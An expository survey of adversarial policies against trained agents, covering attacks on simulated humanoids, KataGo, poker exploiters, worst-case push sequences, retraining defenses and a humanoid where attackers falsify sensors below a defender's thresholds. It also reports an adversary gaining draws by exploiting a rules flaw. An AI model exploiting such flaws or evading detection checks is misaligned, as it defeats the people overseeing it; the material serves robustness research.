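# Adversarial policies and worst-case perturbations that make trained agents fail

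## Trained policies, the states they recover from, and how recovery is measured

An adversarial policy is a decision rule trained to make one particular trained agent, the victim, fail. It may use only the moves open to any ordinary participant. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, demonstrated such policies in games between simulated humanoid robots, where some victims lost to opponents that never stood up. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, then beat KataGo, at the time the strongest publicly available Go program, with adversaries that lose to human amateurs. Engineers run a closely related search on walking robots and other controllers. They look for a worst-case perturbation, which is a change to the state, sensor readings, commands or forces that makes the machine fail although it copes with nearly everything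 else.

How surprising such a failure is depends on what the agent normally recovers from, and on how anyone measured that.

### A walking robot and a Go program

A policy is the trained rule, usually a neural network, that turns an agent's observations into actions. In a four-legged robot like the one in *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026), the policy receives readings from the robot's own body at every control step and outputs position commands for the joints. Low-level controllers carry out the commands, the body moves, and the sensors take new readings. The policy has to work from onboard sensors alone because the robot has no direct measurement of the ground or of its own exact dynamics.

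Nobody writes such a policy by hand. In reinforcement learning an engineer writes a reward function, a running score for things like steady and economical walking, and an algorithm adjusts the network by trial and error until the score is high. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, give the standard formulation, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a reward r, and a discount factor γ that can make later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy π(a | s) with the highest expected total reward,

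J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Training takes so many trials that engineers usually run them in simulation and then copy the trained network to the robot, where each control step requires only one quick pass through the network. They often add noise to the simulated robot and its surroundings, which makes the policy robust to many kinds of uncertainty. But J is an average over the simulated runs, so a fall that occurs once in a billion runs hardly changes it.

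KataGo fits the same scheme, with the board as its observation and a move as its action. Its network has one output that proposes moves and another that estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead before each move. How strongly the program plays depends on the number of positions the search examines, called "visits". An opponent therefore plays against the network and the search together. KataGo learned by self-play, which means it played games against itself and trained on the results.

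When training ends, the weights stop changing. Policy and environment now form a closed loop, in which each responds to the other, and the next state depends only on the present state and on chance:

p_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a).

The robot and its environment form one closed-loop system. KataGo's environment includes its opponent, so each opponent creates a different closed loop, and beating some opponents leaves the loops with others untested.

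### Target sets and three kinds of basin

The target set of a closed loop is the set of outcomes it tends to reach, such as upright walking for the robot or won games for KataGo. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses this tendency to define an optimizing system as one that evolves toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent, since if a programmer overwrites the current estimate mid-run, the following steps will bring it back to 1.414. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest.

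Flint describes robustness by the dimensions along which a system tolerates perturbation and the magnitude it tolerates along each. A self-driving car may recover from being moved elsewhere on the road but fail if a few critical bits in its memory change. Every basin of attraction also has a boundary, beyond which the system no longer moves toward its target. Attacks on trained agents depend on how far away that boundary is in a given direction, which the definition does not specify.

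Flint notes that the idea is close to an old one in dynamical systems theory. In *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025), the target is an attractor, which may be a resting point, a repeating cycle or a chaotic motion, and the basin is the set of starting states whose paths converge to it. A steady gait is one such cycle. A game of Go ends after finitely many moves, so the corresponding condition is reaching a won final position.

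By definition, a system returns to its attractor after a single push that leaves its state inside the basin. Repeated pushes are harder to deal with because their effects can add up. Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, studied systems under sequences of sudden jumps and defined an independence time, after which a disturbed state has probably come back close to its attractor. Pushes spaced further apart than this are effectively separate tests. A faster series may carry a robot out of the basin even if it would have recovered from any one of the pushes alone.

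The word "basin" has come to cover more than regions of states, and it helps to keep the uses apart.

Strictly, a basin of attraction is a set of physical states or board positions, and it is defined for one policy. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) modeled a runner as a point mass on a springy leg. They described its state by the share of its energy held as height, measured once per stride at the top of the flight phase. The policy chose the leg's landing angle, and the run failed if the body hit the ground or the runner reversed direction. With the landing angle fixed in advance, the runner was stable only for a narrow range of angles. Many states outside the basin were still recoverable if the angle could change from stride to stride. Heim and Spröwitz therefore computed the viability kernel, the set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure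 forever. A fall that begins inside the kernel is a shortcoming of the policy, while no controller could prevent one that begins outside it. The same distinction exists in Go between a position that is lost against perfect play and a winning position that KataGo goes on to lose.

People also use "basin" loosely to mean the set of opponents, or of entire disturbance sequences, that a policy survives from its normal starting point. Attackers mostly search the space of possible opponents and sequences, which is far larger than the space of states. A sequence of a hundred pushes along one line has a hundred free parameters, and an opponent that reacts to what it observes is itself a neural network with many weights.

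A loss basin is a region of network weights where training can settle. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, treat training as a function from starting weights to final weights. Working with image and language networks rather than robot controllers, they copied a partly trained network, slightly changed one copy's weights, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. They then checked whether the error rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, which would mean the copies had settled in different basins. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to cause such a rise, but later it was not.

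Which loss basin a network lands in can affect how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found text classifiers in different basins that behaved differently once the data shifted. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how much random noise had to be added to a trained policy's weights before half of 64 altered copies could no longer do the task. Policies from evolution strategies, which improve a policy by randomly varying its weights, withstood 2.2 to 5.7 times as much noise as policies from PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, depending on the threshold for failure. Tolerating more noise in the weights does not imply that a policy can recover from a wider range of physical states, so how hard a shove these policies can take has to be measured separately.

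### What changes when the victim is frozen

Two agents that learn at the same time pose an awkward problem, since each trains against an opponent that keeps changing. Gleave and colleagues removed the difficulty by freezing the victim. Write α for the adversary and ν for the victim, and let T(s, a_α, a_ν) give the next state when both have acted. If the victim's policy π_ν is fixed, its action is a draw from a distribution that depends only on the state, and the attacker can count it as part of the environment:

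T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s).

The same substitution works for the reward. The result is a single-player Markov decision process, which standard reinforcement learning can solve without modification. Gleave and colleagues didn't need access to the victim's weights, but they did need to be able to play against it as often as they liked. The construction is identical for pushes on a robot, where the robot and its policy are the environment and the forces are the attacker's actions.

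Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing still gives the attacker a considerable advantage. The attacker can lose many thousands of practice games while the victim learns nothing from them, and once the attacker finds a trick that works, it keeps working.

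Self-play does not guarantee protection from adversarial policies, even though the agent trains against an opponent that is trying to win. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that each round of self-play produces an agent that beats the previous one, but this amounts to general progress only if beating the latest version implies beating the earlier ones too. That assumption fails in non-transitive games such as rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. In such games, a learner that always improves against its last opponent can cycle through the same strategies.

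In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) pictured real games as a top whose height is overall skill and whose width at each height reflects the number of such cycles. Wang and colleagues read this work as implying that play in games like Go becomes more transitive as skill rises, so cycles should be rare among programs as strong as KataGo. They nevertheless found a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, their adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. They also used the cycle to check that the adversary did not simply play better Go than KataGo, since such a program would not lose to amateurs.

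### Exploitability, and why a trained adversary only bounds it

Game theorists measure a policy's worst case by its exploitability. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let v* be the value of the game, meaning the payoff a player can expect when both sides play perfectly. Let b(π) be the best response to π, the opponent that does most damage to it. The exploitability of π is then

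e(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v(π, b(π)) is what π earns against that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 and choosing at random has an exploitability of 0. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use the same quantity averaged over the two players.

Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree, which is infeasible for Go. Training an adversary β instead gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, e(π). Since b(π) is by definition the most damaging opponent, v(π, β) cannot be lower than v(π, b(π)), so v* − v(π, β) cannot exceed e(π). In a version of Go without draws where the players swap colors evenly, perfect play gives each side half the games, so if an adversary wins 97 percent of them, the victim's exploitability is at least 47 percentage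 points.

Timbers and colleagues checked how tight the bound is in games where the true figure is known. They trained exploiters against deliberately bad players in a simplified two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. The exploiter won 8.71 of a possible 8.80 big blinds per game (the big blind is the larger forced bet) against a player that acts at random. It won only 1.61 of a possible 2.33 against a player that always calls, missing almost a third of the weakness in a policy that is about as simple as a policy can be. A search with a hand-written poker rule found 2.31 against the same player.

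Strong ordinary opponents can be much worse than trained exploiters at taking advantage of an agent's weaknesses. In Leduc poker, a miniature card game, Timbers and colleagues tested a nearly perfect player against an agent trained by a standard algorithm. The player won 30 percent of what a best response would have won, while an exploiter trained to beat the agent reached 93 percent. Perfect play protects a player from losing but doesn't require seeking out the opponent's mistakes.

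A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that beat a chess agent trained for 50,000 steps, but not later versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. But their chess agent could not beat Stockfish, a conventional chess program, on any setting above level 5. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

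*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained a separate exploiter for each seat against a frozen agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and reports the resulting scores as a lower bound. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an exploiter trained with PPO eventually won more than half its games against every policy tested, including those from methods designed for two-player games. These wins are enough, without such a caveat, to show that none of the policies was close to perfect play.

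Timbers and colleagues point out that in chess or Go, a strong agent with a single losing line and an agent that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They propose also recording how much training an exploiter needs. Wang and colleagues did this for KataGo and reported that their attack took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train the program.

### The share survived and the smallest fatal disturbance

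Two common measures of robustness for robots and other physical systems can give very different results. The first is basin stability, the probability that a disturbance drawn at random from a chosen distribution leaves the state inside the basin. If the system recovers in M of N trials, M/N estimates this probability. The second is the size of the smallest disturbance that causes failure. Morr and colleagues call this the minimal critical shock. Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, call it the stability threshold and describe it as the distance to the basin's "thinnest site".

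Klinshov and colleagues compared random sampling and the threshold on a pendulum under a steady external force, a common stand-in for a generator in a power grid. With random sampling, pushes in the direction of the force came out as more dangerous at every force strength they tried. The threshold gave the same result when the force was weak, but above a force of about 0.15 in the model's units, the smallest push that took the pendulum out of the basin was against the force.

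The gap widens with the number of dimensions. For random disturbances of a fixed size q slightly above the threshold σ in an n-dimensional space, Klinshov and colleagues estimate that the share that cause failure scales as (q − σ)^((n−1)/2). With n = 100 the exponent is 49.5, so halving the excess over the threshold cuts this share by a factor of about 800 trillion. Random testing has practically no chance of finding the threshold in such a space, but "a wisely designed perturbation" just above it can disrupt the system.

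Both measures depend on choices made beforehand. Basin stability depends on the distribution of disturbances, much as a win rate depends on the pool of opponents. The threshold depends on how the size of a disturbance is measured, and the search method of Klinshov and colleagues assumes a smooth boundary. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) examined harder cases, including riddled basins, where every point in the basin has points arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. A system with a riddled basin could recover from nearly all random disturbances and still have a threshold of zero.

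### A hundred pushes

A simplified model of a robot illustrates the gap. Each disturbance is a sequence of 100 sideways pushes of at most 100 newtons (N) each. A push to the left can tip or steady the robot, depending on which leg carries the weight, so each push is multiplied by +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern timed to the gait, with 50 of each sign. The robot falls if the signed sum reaches 6,000 N.

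Suppose a tester applies full-strength pushes and chooses left or right by coin toss. Each push adds 100 N if it matches the pattern and subtracts 100 N if it does not, so m matches give a sum of 100 × (2m − 100). The sum reaches 6,000 N only if at least 80 of the 100 pushes match, which has a probability of about 5.6 in 10 billion. A million random trials would almost certainly produce no falls, and a billion would have only about a 43 percent chance of producing at least one.

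A tester who suspects that random pushes are too gentle might push the robot steadily in one direction as hard as possible, but the sum is then exactly zero because the positive and negative terms cancel. An attacker who knows the pattern and times each push to match it needs only 6,000 / 100 = 60 N per push.

| Sequence of 100 pushes | Force per push | Signed sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random left or right | 100 N | between −2,000 and 2,000 N in 96% of trials | almost always stands |
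| Constant direction | 100 N | 0 | stands |
| Matched to the gait, 20 pushes wrong | 100 N | 6,000 N | falls |
| Matched to the gait throughout | 60 N | 6,000 N | falls |

This robot is close to perfect when recovery is measured by the share of random disturbances it survives. However, the smallest disturbance that makes it fall consists of pushes well within the range it normally withstands. The fatal sequences of pushes all lie on one side of a flat boundary in a 100-dimensional space. They are rare because random pushes seldom line up with one particular direction out of so many.

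The toy model leaves out recovery. A real robot corrects itself between pushes, so the effects of early pushes fade, and the effects of pushes on a walking body do not simply add. A real attacker also doesn't know the pattern at the start. If the attacker can measure how far the robot leans at the end of a run, and the lean follows the signed sum, the pattern is easy to learn. The attacker reverses one push, runs the sequence again, keeps the change if the lean increases, and moves on to the next push. About a hundred runs are enough. If the attacker can observe only whether the robot fell, almost every run gives the same result, and the search stalls much as the chess exploiter's did.

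## Simulated humanoids beaten by opponents that fall down or kneel

Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries using only a reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. This gave the adversaries as little to learn from as an attacker has when it sees only whether a robot fell. After training for a small fraction of the victims' training time, the adversaries beat most of the victims, often from positions in which a human player would have given up.

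### Four games and their players

Trapit Bansal and colleagues built the games in 2018 in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies, and published their trained players. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line, and a humanoid blocker wins if the runner fails. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, the goalkeeper wins if it stays near the goal and the ball stays out. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids share a round arena, and one wins if it is still standing after the other falls. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged bodies. Every player observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

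The victims had learned by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze the victims, trained five adversaries against each one from different random starts, and reported the win rate of the best. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, under 3 percent of its victim's total, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

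In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary plays the blocker. It drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over even though the two never touch. The adversary wins 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a blocker trained by self-play. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also wins without standing up.

In sumo, a player that lies down loses at once, so the adversary kneels in the center of the arena instead. One victim tries to tackle it and falls over in 88 percent of games. Adversaries trained against the other two victims win 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary self-play opponents do. These figures depend on a rule change. Under the original rules, a match is a tie if a player falls before its opponent has touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss so that an adversary could win without contact.

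The runner in You Shall Not Pass won 53 percent of games against an ordinary blocker and 14 percent against the adversary. The blocker thus gained 39 percentage points by switching to a new policy. This shows that self-play had not brought the pair to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

The 86 percent figure comes from the best of five adversaries. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues repeated the attack from eight random starts and got an average just above 50 percent. They attribute the difference to the choice of starts. On that estimate, a typical adversary is only about as effective as an ordinary blocker, even though it makes no attempt to block.

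### Whether any strange opponent would do

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar behavior would confuse the victims, which had presumably never met an opponent lying on the ground. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, but 30 to 50 percent in Kick and Defend.

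The result for You Shall Not Pass is the most informative of these. Collapsing doesn't make the blocker lose in this game, yet the runner nearly always gets past a limp one, so the adversary's particular way of lying down must matter. In Sumo Humans, a limp or flailing humanoid falls over and loses whatever the victim does, so we learn little from its losses about how the victim copes with strange opponents. In Kick and Defend, the kicker often fails to score even against a goalkeeper that does nothing, which explains a good part of the adversary's success.

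In a second test, Gleave and colleagues checked whether the adversary works through what the victim observes or by getting in its way. They replaced the runner's readings of its opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. The blinded runner won 99 percent of games against the same adversary. Against an ordinary blocker, blinding the runner raised the blocker's share of wins from 47 to 78 percent. So seeing its opponent normally helps the runner, but the adversary wins by influencing what the runner sees.

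An ideal reasoner would never do worse for having more information, because it could ignore the extra information. The blinded runner has the same body as the normal runner and beats the adversary almost every time, which is direct evidence that the failure was avoidable. These results also add another cycle of the kind self-play can miss: the adversary beats the normal runner, the blinded runner beats the adversary, and the normal runner does better than the blinded one against ordinary blockers.

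*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the blinding test on all four games and on StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. It used adversaries trained with the original method and with a new, stronger one. The new method increases the gap between the adversary's expected reward and the victim's, which matters in games where one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss. The table gives the percentage of games that the victim won or tied.

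| Game | Original attack, victim sighted | Original attack, victim blinded | Stronger attack, victim sighted | Stronger attack, victim blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 45 | 97 | 14 | 94 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48 | 97 | 26 | 98 |
| Sumo Humans | 65 | 68 | 53 | 67 |
| Sumo Ants | 91 | 95 | 86 | 87 |
| StarCraft II | 64 | 98 | 2 | 24 |

The first two rows confirm the original finding. Blinding the victim hardly helps in Sumo Humans, but this result is hard to interpret because a wrestler that cannot see its opponent has trouble fighting it. The StarCraft II results are clearer because the victim can evidently play well enough blind, avoiding defeat in 98 percent of games against the weaker adversary. It still loses about three quarters of its games to the stronger adversary, which must therefore be winning mostly by means other than confusing the victim.

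In Sumo Ants, the stronger adversary exploited a flaw in the rules, which declared a draw if a player fell from the arena without having touched its opponent. The adversary learned to jump off, which prevented the victim from winning in about 88 percent of games. This result is not evidence of how competent the victim is, and any high rate of wins plus ties in this game needs checking for the same trick.

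### More joints to observe, and other differences

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what the victim observes, as others had argued for image classifiers with many inputs. In the two sumo games they compared, an ant's joint positions supply 15 of the numbers its opponent observes, and a humanoid's supply 24. The adversaries won far less often in Sumo Ants, which fits the hypothesis.

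However, the two games differ in more than that number. An ant stands on four legs, so a bad action is less likely to topple it than a humanoid, which has to balance all the time. The victims were also trained separately. With only two body types to compare, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the observations and how much from the legs.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a more controlled test in Simple Push, a two-agent game on a plane. The original attack failed there, so they added a message channel that let each agent send the other a token from a fixed set. The tokens had no effect on movement or reward, so a perfect player would ignore them. The attack succeeded with 50 or 100 possible tokens but not with 10. Since the physics stayed the same, the extra input alone must have made the attack possible.

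Adversaries were also more successful against a victim that relied on its opponent for information. Simple Push has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which is the real target. The aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. Adversaries playing the defender earned almost twice the return of a self-play defender. Those playing the aggressor did only slightly better than a self-play aggressor, even after twice as much training as their victim. Czempin and Gleave think the aggressor is easier to fool because it depends on its opponent's movements for information. The sighted runner in You Shall Not Pass depends on its opponent in a similar way.

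Dimensionality alone also does not determine whether a particular victim is vulnerable. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which players score by hitting each other with a beam, the attack beat some self-play victims but not others, though they differed only in their random starts.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) gives the attacker the power to remove some of the victim's available actions, which no ordinary opponent has. Among variants of Leduc poker, the targeted attacker's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. This is consistent with the idea that the gap between random and targeted interference is wider in larger games, though the poker experiments did not test the effect of joints.

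### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of the victim's policy network, the outputs of its internal units, to see how the adversary affects it. Each timestep gave 128 numbers. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, to the activations from 20,000 timesteps of play against an ordinary opponent, using 20 clusters. They then used the model to calculate how probable the activations were when the victim played other opponents.

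The adversary caused the least probable activations, and the random opponent caused only slightly more probable ones. Unfamiliar ordinary opponents mostly caused activations about as probable as fresh data from the familiar opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they looked as improbable as those from random play. A two-dimensional map of the activations in Kick and Defend also showed that those caused by the adversary were more widely spread than those caused by the random or ordinary opponent.

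These measurements show that the adversary pushes the network into states it rarely enters in normal play, but not that those states make the victim fail. The random opponent takes the network almost as far from normal, yet it almost never wins in You Shall Not Pass. A monitor that flagged improbable activations would catch the adversary, but it would also flag harmless flailing and, in Sumo Humans, competent wrestlers.

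### The repair and the second attack

Gleave and colleagues then continued training the runner in You Shall Not Pass, producing two versions. One played only against the adversary, and the other played against either the adversary or an ordinary blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game. The adversary's win rate dropped from 87 percent to around 10 percent against both versions.

The runner that practiced only against the adversary lost its ability to play against ordinary blockers. The runner with mixed practice did better, but an ordinary blocker still won 57 percent of games against it, up from 48 percent before retraining. In the same game, Wu and colleagues' retrained runner won more than 95 percent of games against the adversary but an average of only 16 percent against a regular opponent. Guo and colleagues avoided most of this loss with mixed practice. Their runner won 93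 percent of games against the adversary and 59 percent against a regular blocker, down from 60 percent before retraining. The loss therefore comes from the choice of practice opponents, and a runner can learn to beat the adversary without getting much worse against regular blockers.

Gleave and colleagues found a more serious problem when they froze the two repaired runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, using a different tactic: they lay on the ground where the runner would trip over them. They also beat the original runner, so the repair cannot have created the weakness to tripping. The first search had found a different weakness.

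Further training taught the runner to withstand opponents that lie down in front of it and make it fall by their posture alone, so the adversary had to switch to physical contact. That is a gain, because contact is harder to arrange and easier to notice. But the protection did not extend far beyond the old failures, and the runner still failed against opponents only slightly different from those it had learned to handle. Gleave and colleagues were encouraged by the shift and proposed repeating the process on a larger scale, continually adding new opponents to the pool.

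It is also less clear that a better runner could avoid the second failure. Blinding the runner showed that a policy could beat the first adversary 99 percent of the time. No comparable test exists for the tripping adversary, and some falls over a body on the ground may be impossible for any controller to prevent. The experiment covered only one game and one round of re-attack, so it does not show whether further rounds would have left the runner with no weaknesses to exploit.

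A victim retrained against one adversary can also still lose to a stronger one, even if the stronger one has not adapted to the retraining. Guo and colleagues retrained a StarCraft II victim against an adversary trained with the original method. The victim then won or tied 87 percent of games against that adversary, but only 4 percent against a stronger adversary trained with their own method. A victim retrained against the stronger adversary won or tied 89 percent of games against it and 99 percent against the weaker one. Czempin and Gleave point out that Guo and colleagues did not train new adversaries against the retrained victims, so these numbers measure protection only against known opponents.

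### Cheaper and more directed searches

Later methods train the adversary on more than the results of its games. Wu and colleagues built an approximate copy of the victim's policy from observed play. They rewarded the adversary for causing large changes in the victim's next action with small changes in the victim's observation, and gave this reward more weight when the adversary's body most influenced the victim's choice. The adversary's average win rate in You Shall Not Pass rose to about 60 percent. It reached 50 percent after 11 million timesteps, compared with about 20 million for the original method. When they assigned the weights at random, the win rate fell to about 40 percent, so the improvement came from picking the right moments.

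Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, also trained a model to imitate the victim and used it to predict what the victim would do in situations the adversary had not yet reached. They report higher rates of wins and ties than earlier attacks achieved on the same four games.

An attacker with access to the victim's network can train an adversary much faster. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), Casper, Killian and colleagues let adversaries in a simulated football game read the victim's internal activations at every timestep. Averaged over 20 victims, these adversaries did as well after 5 million timesteps of training as adversaries without that access after 50 million. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage for defenders, because developers always have access to their own agents' internals and outsiders usually don't.

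In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used one language model to write candidate reward functions for the adversary and a second to pick the best after short training runs. For Sumo Humans, the rewards included a bonus for destabilizing the victim and a penalty for tilting. They then looked for critical states, where replacing the victim's action with a random one does the most damage, and gave the adversary extra reward there. They report higher success rates than earlier methods in several environments. The adversary no longer has to get its first wins by chance, which was the obstacle for the chess exploiter.

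*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game settings in which a multi-agent policy fails. It keeps a varied collection of promising settings and does not need to train an opponent.

### Practice against many opponents

If a victim fails because it has met too few kinds of opponent, training it against a larger and more varied set should help. Czempin and Gleave tested this by training one protagonist against a population of opponents, each starting from different random weights, and then training new adversaries against the frozen protagonist. In Simple Push, training against two opponents gave most of the benefit, and adversaries needed at least as much training as the protagonist to outperform it. In Laser Tag, the benefit grew with the population. With 80 opponents, an adversary needed almost twice as many timesteps to outperform the protagonist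 as it needed against a victim trained by self-play.

That is a modest return given that training 80 opponents takes about 80 times as much computation as training the protagonist alone. The adversaries that kept training did eventually win on average. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many distinct strategies a game allows than on how many numbers describe its state. Simple Push has few sensible strategies, while Laser Tag has many variations. Humanoid games may well be closer to Laser Tag, because a humanoid can lie down, kneel or get in the way in many positions.

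*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed that alternating rounds of attack and retraining need not converge even in simple two-player games, and that in practice the resulting policies stayed vulnerable. Its method, also called PATROL, trains both players together toward an equilibrium. On several of the MuJoCo games, Pong and StarCraft II, new adversaries did worse against PATROL's players than against self-play ones, and no better than the players' own training opponents. The adversaries' odd postures also largely disappeared. In Sumo Ants the results were hard to tell apart from self-play, which fits the difficulty of attacking that game.

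PATROL comes with a proof that its players have a guaranteed minimum performance, but that minimum is the value of the game at equilibrium, which can be low for one side. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, one of the two PATROL players won only 24 percent of games against the other. The proof also applies to the limit that training approaches, whereas any actual policy comes from a finite run, so the evidence that such a policy is safe is again that certain attacks failed against it.

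In *Reinforcement Learning*, the exploiter eventually beat every policy, but almost all the policies from two-player training methods, some of which keep a pool of past opponents, were harder to exploit than one trained by a single-player method. *RoboStriker* (2026) trains humanoid boxers by a form of self-play in which each boxer practices against an average of its opponent's past strategies. The boxers choose from a learned set of movements instead of controlling each joint directly, which stops training from collapsing. The paper compares agents by their win rates against one another over 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts. These win rates don't measure how a boxer would respond to an opponent trained only to beat it, perhaps with movements outside the learned set.

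*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) also had attacking and defending agents revise their methods over several generations on a simulated humanoid, but with a more powerful attacker that could falsify sensor readings and inject motor commands. The defender began by checking the order of messages and the plausibility of reported positions, but the early part of a slowly growing false tilt still got through. Later attacks kept false progress reports below the defender's speed limit and false rotation readings below its threshold. Without an attack, the humanoid reached its goal in all 16 episodes, 8 of which had the defense running. It reached the goal in 10 of 40 episodes with an attack and no defense, and in 25 of 120 with both. Thirty of those 120 episodes used attacks that had done no damage without the defense, but the humanoid reached its goal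 in only 14 of the 30, so the attack and defense together sometimes caused failures that the attack alone did not.

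## Two strategies that defeat superhuman Go programs

The simulated humanoids had modest skill, and each chose its actions with a single pass through a network. KataGo plays far better than any human and looks ahead before it moves. Wang and colleagues targeted it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They found two strategies that beat it. The first leads KataGo to end the game early, under scoring rules that make it the loser. In the second, the adversary captures a huge group of stones that a beginner could have saved.

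### Capture, life and scoring

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills an enemy group's last liberty, the group comes off the board. Stones never move otherwise, so the players mostly compete to fence off areas that the other side cannot invade.

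A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. It usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead. The opponent could capture it at any time, so both players tend to play elsewhere. However, a dead group can come back to life if the stones around it run out of liberties first. These races are common, and players count liberties to work out who will win.

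A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also gets a bonus for moving second, which was 6.5 points in these experiments. Before scoring, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Computer programs often play under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which need no agreement because they count all stones left on the board as alive. An empty area that touches stones of both colors belongs to nobody. Wang and colleagues used a version that differs only in removing enemy stones from areas that a simple algorithm can prove safe. Elsewhere, a player must capture any dead enemy stones in an area to get credit for it.

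### How KataGo combines a network with search

David Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, presented KataGo as a much cheaper relative of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by self-play. Of its network's two outputs, the policy head gives each legal move a probability and the value head estimates the chance of winning. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each pass through the tree, or playout, starts from the current board and repeatedly follows the move c with the highest score

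V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined after move c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for the move, N(c) is the number of earlier playouts that went through it, and ΣN is the sum of N over all the available moves. When the playout reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages along the path. After the last playout, KataGo usually plays the move with the most playouts.

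The second term directs playouts to moves that have a high probability from the policy head but have had few playouts so far. A move with a low probability can go untried for a long time. Suppose move A has a probability of 0.9 and an average value of 0.98, where 1 is a certain win, and move B has a probability of 0.001. With the constants in Wu's paper, an untried B starts with a provisional value of about 0.79. If we ignore the other moves, the search first tries B after roughly 30,000 playouts.

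During training, the policy head learns to predict how the search will divide its playouts, and the value head learns to predict who wins. The improved network then makes the next search better. This works well when the network's errors are small or scattered, because looking a few moves ahead averages them out. But if the network overrates the same group in every position along a line of play, the search's averages stay wrong until its playouts reach the group's capture.

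Wang and colleagues mainly attacked the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time, which had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor). They estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search and surpasses the best humans at about 128 visits per move. The estimate combines results between different programs, so it assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to others. That assumption seems safe for ordinary opponents, and 4,096 visits is far enough above 128 to leave a wide margin for error.

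### Training an adversary against a frozen KataGo

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this level of access. The humanoid adversaries had less, since they learned only from playing.

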